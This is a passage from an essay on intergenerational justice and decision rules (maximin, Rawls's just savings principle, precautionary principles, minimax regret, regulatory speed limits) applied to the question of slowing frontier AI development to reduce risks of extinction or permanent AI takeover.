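In the worked example, extinction leaves a minimum of 6 and subjugation a minimum of 1. So if catastrophe were certain, a maximin planner would prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that left later people poor but glad to be alive. That is a strong reason not to rely on pure maximin for choices that affect whether humanity survives.

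### Giving weight to how long humanity lasts

The economist Klaus Nehring suggested to Llavador and colleagues that they multiply the lowest welfare by the number of generations. They use a more general formula:

W = (1 + (T − 1)β) × min{u₁, ..., u_T}

If β is zero, this is ordinary maximin, and if β is 1, it is Nehring's version. Values in between give the length of history some weight.

In the worked example, a small weight β is enough to reverse the result for extinction. With β at 1, slowing ranks higher if humanity would otherwise last at least three generations. If humanity would otherwise last 100 generations, slowing ranks higher if β is above about 1.3 percent.

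The formula also limits how much the living should sacrifice for later people, because a sacrifice by the worst-off generation lowers the value of the whole history. Raising the chance of survival from 90 to 98 percent justifies giving up at most about 8 percent of the first generation's welfare, however long the future might be. Bostrom's utilitarian calculation has no such limit. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, but finds utilitarianism too demanding, might accept this compromise.

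But Llavador and colleagues warn that Nehring's version can lead to the repugnant conclusion. If β is 1, a thousand generations at a welfare of 1 are as good as a hundred generations at 10. More generations can therefore make up for lower welfare, even though the formula doesn't count people.

### Generations that overlap

Simple maximin models assume that one generation is gone before the next arrives, so later people can never repay earlier ones. Phelps and Riley (1978) let generations overlap in *Rawlsian Growth*. According to the HET Website, people who save when young can then be partly repaid in old age, so maximin no longer has to imply zero saving.

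The same could be true of a slowdown. Suppose the first generation gives up 0.6 units of welfare while it is young, and the next generation fully compensates it with better pensions and medical care if the slowdown succeeds. The first generation's expected welfare is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92, compared with 9.6 at full speed. This makes slowing the better choice even if the catastrophe is extinction and people who never exist don't count. Compensation for half of the 0.6 would be just enough, and full compensation would take little from the next generation, which has 100 units.

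Unlike in Broome's proposal, younger people would repay the living during their lifetimes, perhaps through taxes on AI profits. But repayment has the same weakness, since it can make up for delayed income but not delayed cures, and the oldest people would have little time to benefit.

Many parents would accept some loss for their children without being repaid. If the first generation gives its successors' expected welfare even 4 percent as much weight as its own, slowing scores higher in the extinction case, 13.25 to 13.20. This assumes that people regard having no descendants as a loss.

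Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta found in the 1970s that adding parental concern to maximin can also lead one generation to make a plan that a later one has reason to abandon. For example, the first generation might want its children and grandchildren to consume a lot, even if that left less for people further on. The grandchildren would care more about those later people than the first generation did, and might change the plan. Guillermo Calvo showed in 1978, however, that a consistent plan is possible in a standard growth model. The problem matters more for a slowdown that lasts decades than for one that the same people could complete in a year or two.

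### Mixing maximin with a utilitarian sum

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long think that both discounted utilitarianism and maximin ignore too many people. Changes to the welfare of very distant generations can't reverse a discounted utilitarian's ranking, and maximin disregards everyone except the worst-off generation. Under maximin, for example, a history in which the first generation gets 1 and all later ones get 2 is no better than one in which everybody gets 1. Their mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, named partly after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, combines the two:

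W = θ × (lowest welfare) + (1 − θ) × (discounted sum of welfare)

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1. A society using this criterion can ask a poor generation to save if later people would gain enough, but the first term counts against making that generation much poorer.

*The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle* (Figuieres, Long and Tidball, 2016) shows that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under the mixed criterion than under discounted utilitarianism. In its fully solved example, raising θ, the weight on the worst-off generation, makes the poorest generations better off.

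In the extinction case of the worked example, suppose later welfare counts half as much as present welfare, and the worst-off generation is the one with the lowest expected welfare. The discounted sum is then 54.6 at full speed and 58.3 with the slowdown. With 90 percent of the weight on the worst-off generation, the mixed score is 14.1 at full speed and 14.2 with the slowdown. Slowing scores higher as long as that weight, θ, is below about 93 percent.

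This result depends on treating the absence of a happy generation as a loss. Someone who thinks possible people don't matter would leave the possible generation's 100 out of the sum, and full speed would then score higher at any θ. The mixed criterion is a good fix for the problem Solow's result exposed, because it can justify saving for people who will exist. But it doesn't settle whether preventing extinction benefits anyone besides the living. Society would also have to choose θ, and people who already disagree about slowing AI would probably disagree about that too.

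### When maximin supports slowing

Maximin clearly supports a slowdown that makes people alive today better off. This condition may be easier to meet in practice than in the worked example, where the loss of 0.6 out of 10 is equivalent to nearly five years of an 80-year life. Most people would lose much less from a delay of a year or two. In the extinction case, slowing raises the first generation's own expected welfare if the loss from delay is less than about 0.33, or 2.6 years of such a life.

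The first month of delay in Gan's milder scenario is worthwhile even counting only people alive today, so maximin supports it too.

Maximin can support a longer slowdown, even one that harms the living more than it protects them, if the main danger is that later people will be permanently badly off. In the worked example, slowing gives the higher expected minimum only if subjugated people would have a welfare below about 2.65, roughly a quarter of today's level. People who fear that AI would treat humans cruelly therefore have a much better maximin argument for a long slowdown than people who fear a quick extinction.

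Living people may also choose to give more than maximin requires. Roemer treats equal welfare as a right that the worst-off generation can waive, for example because it wants its descendants to live better. In his climate model, if the first generation gives up less than 1 percent of its quality of life, everyone's welfare can grow by about 1 percent a year afterwards, a trade he finds attractive.

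People today could waive the same right in order to slow AI, and many might if they lost only a little income. But a majority who are healthy can't waive it on behalf of patients who need a cure.

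## What do just savings and other duties between generations require?

Instead of maximin, Rawls wanted a rule that would require some sacrifice without letting later people demand everything, and he made its goal just institutions rather than prosperity. That goal matters for AI because slowing it might make later people somewhat poorer, while racing might take away their self-government.

### Why Rawls wanted a separate rule for saving

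Within a single society, Rawls accepted inequality only if it benefits the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle. For example, surgeons may earn more than cleaners if the higher pay leaves cleaners better off too. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024) explains why this rule fails between generations. When an early generation saves, its poorest members lose, and their descendants can never repay them. The difference principle would therefore forbid saving, much as maximin did in Solow's model.

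Rawls thought that would be disastrous, but he also wanted to avoid the utilitarian alternative. In the 2020 talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen cites a model by Kenneth Arrow in which a utilitarian society without pure time preference should save at least two thirds of its output.

Rawls's just savings principle says that each generation must pass on enough for just institutions to take hold and last. It sets the share of income to save at each level of wealth. During the accumulation stage, a poor society should save a little and a richer one should save more, because saving is easier for it. Once just institutions are secure, a steady stage begins, and people need only maintain those institutions and the wealth they depend on. Rawls followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that an economy could then stop growing without injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's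 *Intergenerational Justice*, he also held that people in this stage should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

### A rule one would want one's ancestors to have kept

Rawls derived principles of justice from a thought experiment, the original position. In it, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or which generation they belong to. But they know that they all live at the same time. Their choice can't change how much their ancestors saved, so each person seems to gain by saving nothing.

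In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the people choosing a rule care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected in 1977 that he had built the conclusion into the premises. He hadn't said how much parents care, and some people have no children. She pointed out that Rawls already assumed everyone would obey the chosen rule. If that includes earlier generations, people who choose a rule that requires saving can expect to have had ancestors who saved. Rawls accepted the point, and in his later work the right rule is the one that members of any generation would want all earlier generations to have followed.

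Mogensen finds the word "want" unclear here. People might most want their ancestors to have saved nearly everything, which would bring back the extreme demands Rawls was trying to avoid. They might also want their ancestors to have acted exactly as they did, because otherwise different people would have been born, but that doesn't make their ancestors' actions just.

He solves this by assuming that the people choosing follow evidential decision theory. Under this theory, the best choice is the one you would be happiest to learn you had made, even if it causes nothing. Choosing a savings rule can't make anyone's ancestors save, but if every generation follows the same rule, choosing to save is good news because it indicates that earlier generations saved too. People then weigh that news against what they would give up by saving. This explains why they would save something, but the amount still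 depends on how they handle uncertainty.

### Does justice require more growth?

Picchio accepts Rawls's method but thinks it leads to a different rule, under which every generation must leave the next one richer. He compares three rules using made-up income levels.

| Savings rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
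| Growth in every generation | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

Maximin favours no saving because that option has the highest minimum. Picchio argues for maximax, the rule that prefers the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks maximax is reasonable when people can't estimate the probabilities, could gain a lot, and face no outcome they would find hard to accept. People who turn out to belong to the first generation would lose only one unit of income, so he concludes that everyone should take that chance and choose permanent growth.

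If Picchio is right, a society that stopped growing would wrong its descendants. But his argument doesn't support racing to build frontier AI. He rejects very high savings rates because they would make life unacceptable for early generations, and growth that carried a serious risk of extinction or permanent oppression would fail the same test. His rule also requires only a very small increase from one generation to the next. Even at 2 percent growth a year, incomes rise by about 64 percent in 25 years, so a society could slow frontier AI and still satisfy his rule.

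Under Rawls's own rule, once just institutions are secure, a generation that forgoes faster growth does not wrong later ones. According to Picchio, Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries go further and conclude that extra saving in this steady stage is usually unjust, because poor people could have used the money now that is set aside for richer descendants.

Many countries, however, have not reached the steady stage and still have a duty to save. Growth from AI might help them pay for courts and schools. A slowdown that kept such a country from establishing just institutions would wrong its later generations. But Rawls thought a society could be just without a high standard of living, so probably no country needs AI much stronger than today's to become just.

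### When institutions may not survive

A society in the steady stage must still maintain its institutions. If AI systems took permanent control and left people alive but powerless, later generations would have no self-government to maintain. They could complain of this even if they would never have been born without the race to build AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people are harmed if their lives fall below a decent threshold, whether or not they would otherwise have existed.

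Rawls also ranked just savings above the difference principle, so a society may not raise living standards, even for its poorest members, by endangering the institutions that later people will need. This is the clearest support his theory gives for slowing AI.

The same duty counts against a slowdown that helped a dictatorship gain lasting power. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) cites economist Bryan Caplan's fear that AI surveillance and longer lives could let dictators keep power for a very long time. Someone who wants to protect self-government therefore has to compare the danger from AI with the danger from whoever would take the lead in a slowdown.

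Extinction would also end just institutions. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that people in Rawls's original position would care greatly about preventing it. The paper defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of two capacities that Rawls thought fundamental: a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Both extinction and inescapable oppression fit this definition. People in the original position don't know when they live, so they have no reason to favour the present, and Porter and Gibbons think no generation would want its ancestors to have neglected dangers that threatened its existence.

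They use this conclusion to question Rawls's requirement of democracy. Voters know little about complicated risks and politicians focus on the next election, so people in the original position have some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to allow experiments with liberal systems that don't give everyone an equal vote. That would be an odd way to protect humanity from AI, since equal political power is part of what a takeover would destroy. But one can accept their argument about existential risk without giving up democracy.

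Porter and Gibbons's argument doesn't establish that AI is an existential risk. People in the original position, behind the veil of ignorance, may rely only on well-established general facts. Porter and Gibbons include the dangers of nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these, but treat the danger from misaligned AI as disputed. People in the original position could agree on a duty to guard against existential risks, and real governments would then have to judge whether frontier AI is one.

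A more serious difficulty is that anyone who asks what her ancestors should have done already exists. Suppose each generation accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction in return for doubling its descendants' income. Humanity has only a 66 percent chance of surviving the first four gambles, but people in the fifth generation know that all four succeeded, and they are 16 times as rich as the first generation. They may be glad that their ancestors took the risk. The problem is clear on Mogensen's reading, because nothing these people learn about the past can make them doubt that they are alive.

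People behind the veil of ignorance would still object to a 10 percent risk to their own lives. Self-interest therefore gives them a reason to prevent extinction, but mainly for the sake of whoever is alive when the danger comes. A lasting loss of self-government is different, because any of them might turn out to be living under it, so each would want all their ancestors to have avoided that risk.

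### Who takes part in the choice?

If the original position included people who may never exist, someone in it would have a stake in preventing extinction. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, see two problems with this. It gives a say to people who will never live under the rules. It also requires them to compare existing with never existing, which may make no sense.

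Porter and Gibbons include only one actual generation. They think the duty to prevent catastrophe comes from fair cooperation over time, so it doesn't depend on the claims of particular future people. This account works well for a danger passed on to people who will be born, but it is less clear what is unfair about having no next generation.

Leaving possible people out of the choice can even make extinction look just. Suppose the first generation can either save for a second one or consume everything and have no children. If its choice determines whether a second generation exists, the people choosing can infer that they are the first. They gain most by consuming everything, which leaves no later generation to object.

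Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this by assuming that the choice is only evidence of which rules society follows. The people choosing can then be everyone who ever lives. Someone who chooses saving doesn't learn that she is in the first generation, because she may be in the richer second one.

They conclude that these people would choose the plan with the highest expected average welfare of those who exist. In the extinction case of the earlier example, if the two generations are the same size, expected average welfare is 50.1 at full speed and 53.7 with the slowdown, so slowing is better.

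But this rule counts later people only through their effect on the average. Suppose a hundred later generations would live at 5 if humanity survived. Average welfare would then be about 5, but it would be 6 if humanity went extinct after the first generation, so extinction would be preferable under this rule. That is hard to accept if lives at 5 are well worth living. Gustafsson and Mogensen acknowledge that objections to average utilitarianism may count against their whole way of deriving justice from a contract.

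Some philosophers give a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on possible people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty, owed to past and present people, not to wilfully destroy valuable things they passed on or the conditions their projects depend on. For example, restoring a forest that will take 200 years to mature depends on people still existing then. This duty explains why even a painless extinction would be a loss to people alive today. But AI companies are not trying to destroy anything, and the duty rules out recklessness less clearly than it rules out deliberate destruction.

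The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument fits AI better. She holds that creating a means of extinction, or bringing it closer, damages people's security even if nobody ever dies from it.

### Sustainability and the planetary trust

Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, argues that because nobody is responsible for when they are born, it is unjust to leave later people fewer opportunities for a good life than we have. He counts opportunities rather than satisfaction because people can get used to a damaged environment and stop wanting what they have lost. People raised under permanent AI control might likewise be content, but on Barry's view they would still lack opportunities we owed them.

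The duty Barry describes can require us to leave later people more than a decent minimum. We would violate it if we left them comfortable but with fewer opportunities than we have. Gosseries's *Theories of intergenerational justice* similarly distinguishes egalitarian theories from the idea that sustainability only requires everyone to have enough.

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed that each generation holds the planet in trust for the next and must conserve the variety of resources and choices, the quality of the planet, and fair access to its benefits. A trustee may use what she holds, but she shouldn't gamble all of it for her own benefit. On that reading, the trust would forbid racing toward AI that might take permanent control, at least when a modest delay would greatly reduce the risk.

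In *Environmental Slow AI*, Utz (2026) applies Brown Weiss's trust to AI's use of resources instead, criticising chatbots and image generators that produce more than people need. In one month, training GPT-4 used 6 percent of the city water of West Des Moines, Iowa. Utz wants companies to show users how much energy each request uses, make outputs smaller by default and delete files that nobody chooses to keep. Companies could do all this without slowing the development of more capable models.

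*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes that everyone alive today have fair access to AI, and that its use leave later people with adequate energy and infrastructure. This proposal doesn't have to conflict with slowing frontier AI. If governments made companies reserve computing power for customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, more people could use existing models while stronger ones came later.

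In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) connect the idea of having enough with the danger of catastrophe. They are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They argue that AI is more dangerous in an economy devoted to growth, because companies compete on profit and speed, and because AI trained to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources. They propose limiting computing and data-centre energy, putting AI labs under non-profit ownership, and favouring AI tools over AI that acts on its own.

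Rawls said only that growth beyond a certain point is unnecessary. O'Neill and colleagues give a reason to think that pursuing it could also endanger what society already has. Their argument about competition is persuasive, and it fits Gan's finding that companies race harder than is best for them collectively. Their worry about training is weaker, because companies train models to do tasks for people, not to raise GDP. They also don't estimate how much their reforms would lower the risk. Governments could still race for military power after giving up growth, and a cap on energy would restrict a cancer research model as much as a dangerous agent.

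### A floor doesn't set a price

All these duties protect a minimum of institutions, opportunities or resources, but they don't determine how much we should give up for a better chance of keeping it. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover from 10 to 9 percent. Institutions will probably survive with or without the delay, but neither choice guarantees that they will.

If just savings takes absolute priority over living standards, society should accept a year of lower incomes to reduce the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point. Few people would agree to that. The duty could instead be to keep the risk below an acceptable level, but someone would have to choose that level. Rawls gives no figure, and he also left open the rates in his savings schedule.

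His question about earlier generations helps a little. If antibiotics had come with a 5 percent chance of a permanent world dictatorship, and waiting two years would have cut that chance to 1 percent, many people today would want their grandparents to have waited, even though some patients would have died. Far fewer would want them to have waited 50 years, or to have waited two years to reduce the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point.

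Rawls also wanted saving to place no excessive burden on any one generation. By that standard, a delay of a few months is much easier to defend than one of several decades, even if the longer delay kept making AI safer. But this is a judgement about a fair share of the burden, and we can't derive a specific number of months from the principle.

### People who are poor or ill now

Barrett and Schmidt take seriously the complaint that we shouldn't worry about possible people in the far future while there is so much injustice today. They reply that the two concerns often support the same policies. For example, pandemics hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing and preparing for pandemics serves justice now as well as later. Slowing AI is a harder case because it could delay cures for patients who need them now.

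Barrett and Schmidt also ask who would be wronged if humanity died out. We owe justice to people, and after an extinction there would be no later people to whom we had failed to give it. One answer is that we have a general duty to promote justice, owed to nobody in particular. But if justice only means the absence of injustice, an empty world is perfectly just, and if more justice is always better, we may have to create as many fairly treated people as possible. They leave this problem open, and it limits how far justice alone can support a sacrifice to prevent extinction.

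Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, would override the patients' claims. They can appeal to what Barrett and Schmidt call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which holds that consequences outweigh other moral concerns when enough is at stake, as in a war or a natural disaster. If 10^14 people are still to come, a conservative estimate that amounts to more than 10,000 for everyone alive today, nearly every decision about humanity's survival is an emergency of this kind. The argument fails for anyone who thinks that possible people don't count, or that many small harms can't together outweigh a grave harm to one person. It is more convincing when the danger is a takeover that would gravely harm people who will actually live.

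Rawls's priority for basic needs gives patients a better defence than his difference principle does. Porter and Gibbons point out that he put basic needs ahead of even the basic liberties, because people can't use their liberties without food and health. Someone who will die without a new drug has an urgent claim based on basic needs, but an investor who wants higher returns does not. A government could therefore justify a slowdown that reduced profits much more easily than one that delayed cures.

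This priority doesn't settle the conflict, because a catastrophe would also deprive people, including the patients waiting for a cure, of their basic needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how to resolve conflicts between present and future claims of justice. But a government that slows frontier AI can reduce the conflict by paying for narrower medical AI and ordinary health care in poor countries, where many people die of diseases doctors already know how to treat.

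## Should an uncertain society plan for the worst case?

Most calculations about slowing AI need a probability of catastrophe, but there is no estimate that everyone trusts. Some philosophers and lawyers think a society in that position should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule is also maximin, but it compares possible outcomes for a single society that doesn't know how likely each one is. People could apply maximin between generations even if they knew exactly what would happen, so someone can accept either version without the other.

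Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write welfare as w(c, s), where c is the policy and s is a possible state of the world. Maximin then chooses the policy that achieves

max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)]

Under this formula, society finds the lowest welfare each policy could lead to and picks the policy for which that number is highest. The formula doesn't use probabilities.

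The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the obvious choice. But if the chance of being shot under A were only one in 10 million, and B nearly always ended in the slap, A might be better.

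### When ignoring the odds makes sense

Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gave three conditions for using it. First, people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of any they assign. Second, they care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures. Third, the other options could have outcomes they could hardly accept.

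Under Gardiner's core precautionary principle, a society should guard against the worst case when these conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle matches people's intuitions even in such cases, and instead proposes a few practical precautions from navigation.

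The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical of maximin than Gardiner. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it generally a bad idea for regulators, because it is likely to leave people worse off. But he defends it for some catastrophic risks in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks that people can measure. Critics say only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, and Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people have probabilities to work with.

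In his view, the rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, both offer similar gains, and caution requires giving up fairly little. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing the odds. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, while another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but a good one if it is a matter of life and death.

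Sunstein applies this reasoning to AI with some hesitation. He thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Still, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example. He notes that earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

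### Are the odds really unknown?

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk, because they probably echo published polls.

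Researchers who have worked at the leading labs also disagree. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no stated time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such figures.

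The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the estimates have some basis. A forecaster can divide the danger into steps: people build superhuman AI, they fail to align it, and it wipes them out. Each step has partial precedents, such as machines that beat people at chess and invasive species that drive native animals extinct. The forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Tokson also recommends maximin for AI, but his defense of the estimates weakens that recommendation, because the better the estimates are, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores them.

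A rough range for the risk is often enough to decide whether to delay. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and AI halving the death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.6 percentage points. If a year of safety research removes two thirds of the risk, roughly as Gan's fitted figure implies, the delay is worthwhile at any starting risk above 0.9 percent. If it removes only a tenth, the starting risk must be above 6 percent. The researchers' median of 5 percent lies between these thresholds. For someone near that median, knowing how well safety research works matters more than knowing whether the risk is 4 percent or 8 percent.

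People can also give bad outcomes extra weight when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that wanting to avoid risk is a better basis for precaution than disliking unknown probabilities. It also defends views that give the worst case more weight but still consider other outcomes. Rough probability estimates are therefore compatible with caution about AI, but they make it hard to justify ignoring probability altogether.

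### What caution secures

AI partly meets Rawls's second condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expect large gains in health and income but almost no change in life satisfaction by 2040, however fast AI advances. Healthy people in rich countries might therefore give up some extra growth without much regret.

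Someone dying of a disease that AI could soon make treatable would deny that she cares little for the gains. Caution doesn't secure an acceptable minimum for her either, because she dies if the cure comes late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a reading of the condition on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. That reading explains why higher incomes can't compensate for extinction, but it doesn't answer the patient's objection, because higher incomes can't compensate for her death either.

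### Disaster on both sides

Maximin also requires a cautious option with a tolerable worst case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers governments deciding whether to sign a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence. Humanity goes extinct if they wrongly refuse, whereas if they wrongly halt, they lose economic, medical and military benefits and may be overtaken by countries that ignore the treaty. Given those outcomes, maximin clearly favours signing.

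But a country that ignored the treaty could also build superintelligence carelessly and kill everyone. Without advanced AI, people might fail to stop an engineered pandemic or prevent a nuclear war. If extinction is the worst outcome of both policies, maximin ranks them equally. And if the rival's AI might keep people alive in permanent misery, while the home country's AI would at worst kill them, maximin favours racing.

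Sunstein raised a general version of this objection in *Paralyzing Principle* (Cato Institute, 2002). He argued that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is one reply. A very unlikely threat can still be credible if scientific arguments support it, such as a known mechanism or a similar event in the past. This rules out far-fetched stories in which precaution destroys the world, but not pandemics, wars or rivals. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert attributes only about 30 percent of that risk to AI. But humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the forecasts don't show that a world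 without advanced AI faces a credible threat of extinction. A reckless rival is harder to dismiss, because anyone who thinks an American company could lose control of superintelligence has to accept that a Chinese one could too.

Defenders of precaution also reply that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal, and that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall level of threat. This is sensible, but judging that level requires at least rough probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid. A government can do more by improving the cautious option. A slowdown that includes China and comes with spending on vaccines makes the worst case less likely than an American halt alone does, although under strict maximin a lower chance of extinction doesn't count in a policy's favor.

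Like Martin and Pindyck, Sunstein warns against paying to eliminate every possible catastrophe, because a society might then have nothing left for ordinary dangers that are almost certain to arrive. He suggests a compromise based on studies of how people divide goods, in which most participants chose to maximize the average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A similar compromise for AI would keep the danger below some limit and then pursue the benefits, much as Gan's risk ceilings do.

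### A speed limit for a company that knows more

A robust policy is meant to work tolerably well however the policymaker's uncertainties are resolved. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for one in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a company decides in each period how far to scale it up. Scaling up can't be undone, and it increases the technology's benefit or harm.

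The regulator knows only that the company is at least as well informed as it is and more willing to gamble. It doesn't know what the company has learned privately or exactly what the company wants. If society's payoff is v, the company's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, the company gives gains more weight relative to losses than society does. This might be because it keeps an outsized share of the profits or doesn't bear all of the harm.

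The regulator sets the speed limit by capping the technology's scale in each period at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The company pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap, and may not exceed it. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and stops raising it after bad news.

A single cap works because the company may want to go faster than society does, but never slower. Suppose a further step brings society 10 if the technology is beneficial and −30 if it is harmful, while the company gets 20 or −10. Leaving aside the value of waiting for news, society wants the step only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, whereas the company wants it up to 67 percent. If the company privately learns that the chance is 80 percent, it stops by itself, as society would want. So the regulator only has to prevent the company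 from going too fast, and can let it decide when to go slower.

If the company knows no more than the regulator, society can do no better than it would under direct control. No policy can guarantee more than that, because the regulator can't rule this case out. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit never does worse than direct control, whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The company therefore gains nothing by waiting for the regulator to change its mind.

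This "worst case" is the worst that the company's knowledge and motives could produce, not the worst that the technology could do. The regulator in the model starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and averages over the good and bad outcomes, so the best speed limit may allow some chance of extinction. Someone who has no idea how dangerous AI is can't calculate that limit, and someone who follows strict maximin might not accept it.

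The guarantee also depends on the company wanting to move faster than society does. A company that captures little of a cure's value might move too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up. The model includes only one company, so the guarantee does not cover a foreign rival.

The basic model leaves out safety research, but Koh and Sanguanmoo extend it so that a harmful technology can become safe over time. This happens more slowly the further the technology has scaled up. A speed limit is still the best policy in this version, partly because it allows more time for the technology to become safe. They don't say how strict the limit should be for AI. Writing in June 2026, they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm.

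Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covers only learning from development, not from waiting. The company's private learning does the most damage when, as long as no bad news arrives, it keeps the company just optimistic enough to continue. The paper recommends a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs, and shows that policies without the best worst-case guarantee can do very badly when the company learns this way.

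### Minimising regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin as too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, society chooses the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the welfare a policy produces and the best welfare any available policy could have produced in the same circumstances. In this invented example, the two rules lead to different policies.

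| Policy | Welfare if AI is safe | Welfare if AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Long delay | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A society using maximin would choose the long delay, because its worst outcome is 20 rather than 0. A society using minimax regret would choose full speed, because delaying loses 40 if AI is safe, while full speed loses only 20 if AI is dangerous. Now suppose the choice is between full speed and a shorter delay that would give 90 if AI is safe and 15 if it is dangerous. The greatest regret is then 10 for the delay and 15 for full speed, so a society using either rule would choose the delay.

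Minimax regret also partly solves the problem that either policy could end in disaster. If an asteroid might kill everyone under either policy, both have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin can't choose between them. But both policies have zero regret if the asteroid hits, so that possibility doesn't affect the minimax regret choice.

The rule is less neutral about probabilities than it looks. With two policies and two states, it always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely, an assumption Sunstein calls arbitrary. Its choice also depends on which states people include. Suppose they add a third state in which delay lets a reckless rival destroy everything, while full speed produces 70. The short delay's greatest regret rises from 10 to 70, and the rule switches to full speed, however unlikely the third state is.

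Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, deal with this by giving each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, these weights needn't add up to 1. If the story about the rival gets a weight of 0.1 and the other two states keep a weight of 1, its regret counts as 7 and the short delay is best again. Maximin doesn't work well with such weights. If welfare is positive, a lower weight brings it closer to zero, which makes the state look worse instead of less important, and a state with zero weight becomes the worst case for every policy.

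They also allow a weight for "none of the above", meaning surprises nobody has thought of. Suppose such a surprise could leave society 100 units worse off under full speed than under the long delay, and could never make the delay the worse choice. Any weight above 0.4 would then give full speed a greater regret than the delay's 40, and the rule would favour waiting. But Sunstein warns that new technology can also bring unexpected "miracles". If fast AI might produce an unforeseen benefit just as large, surprises would add the same regret to both options and would no longer be a reason to wait.
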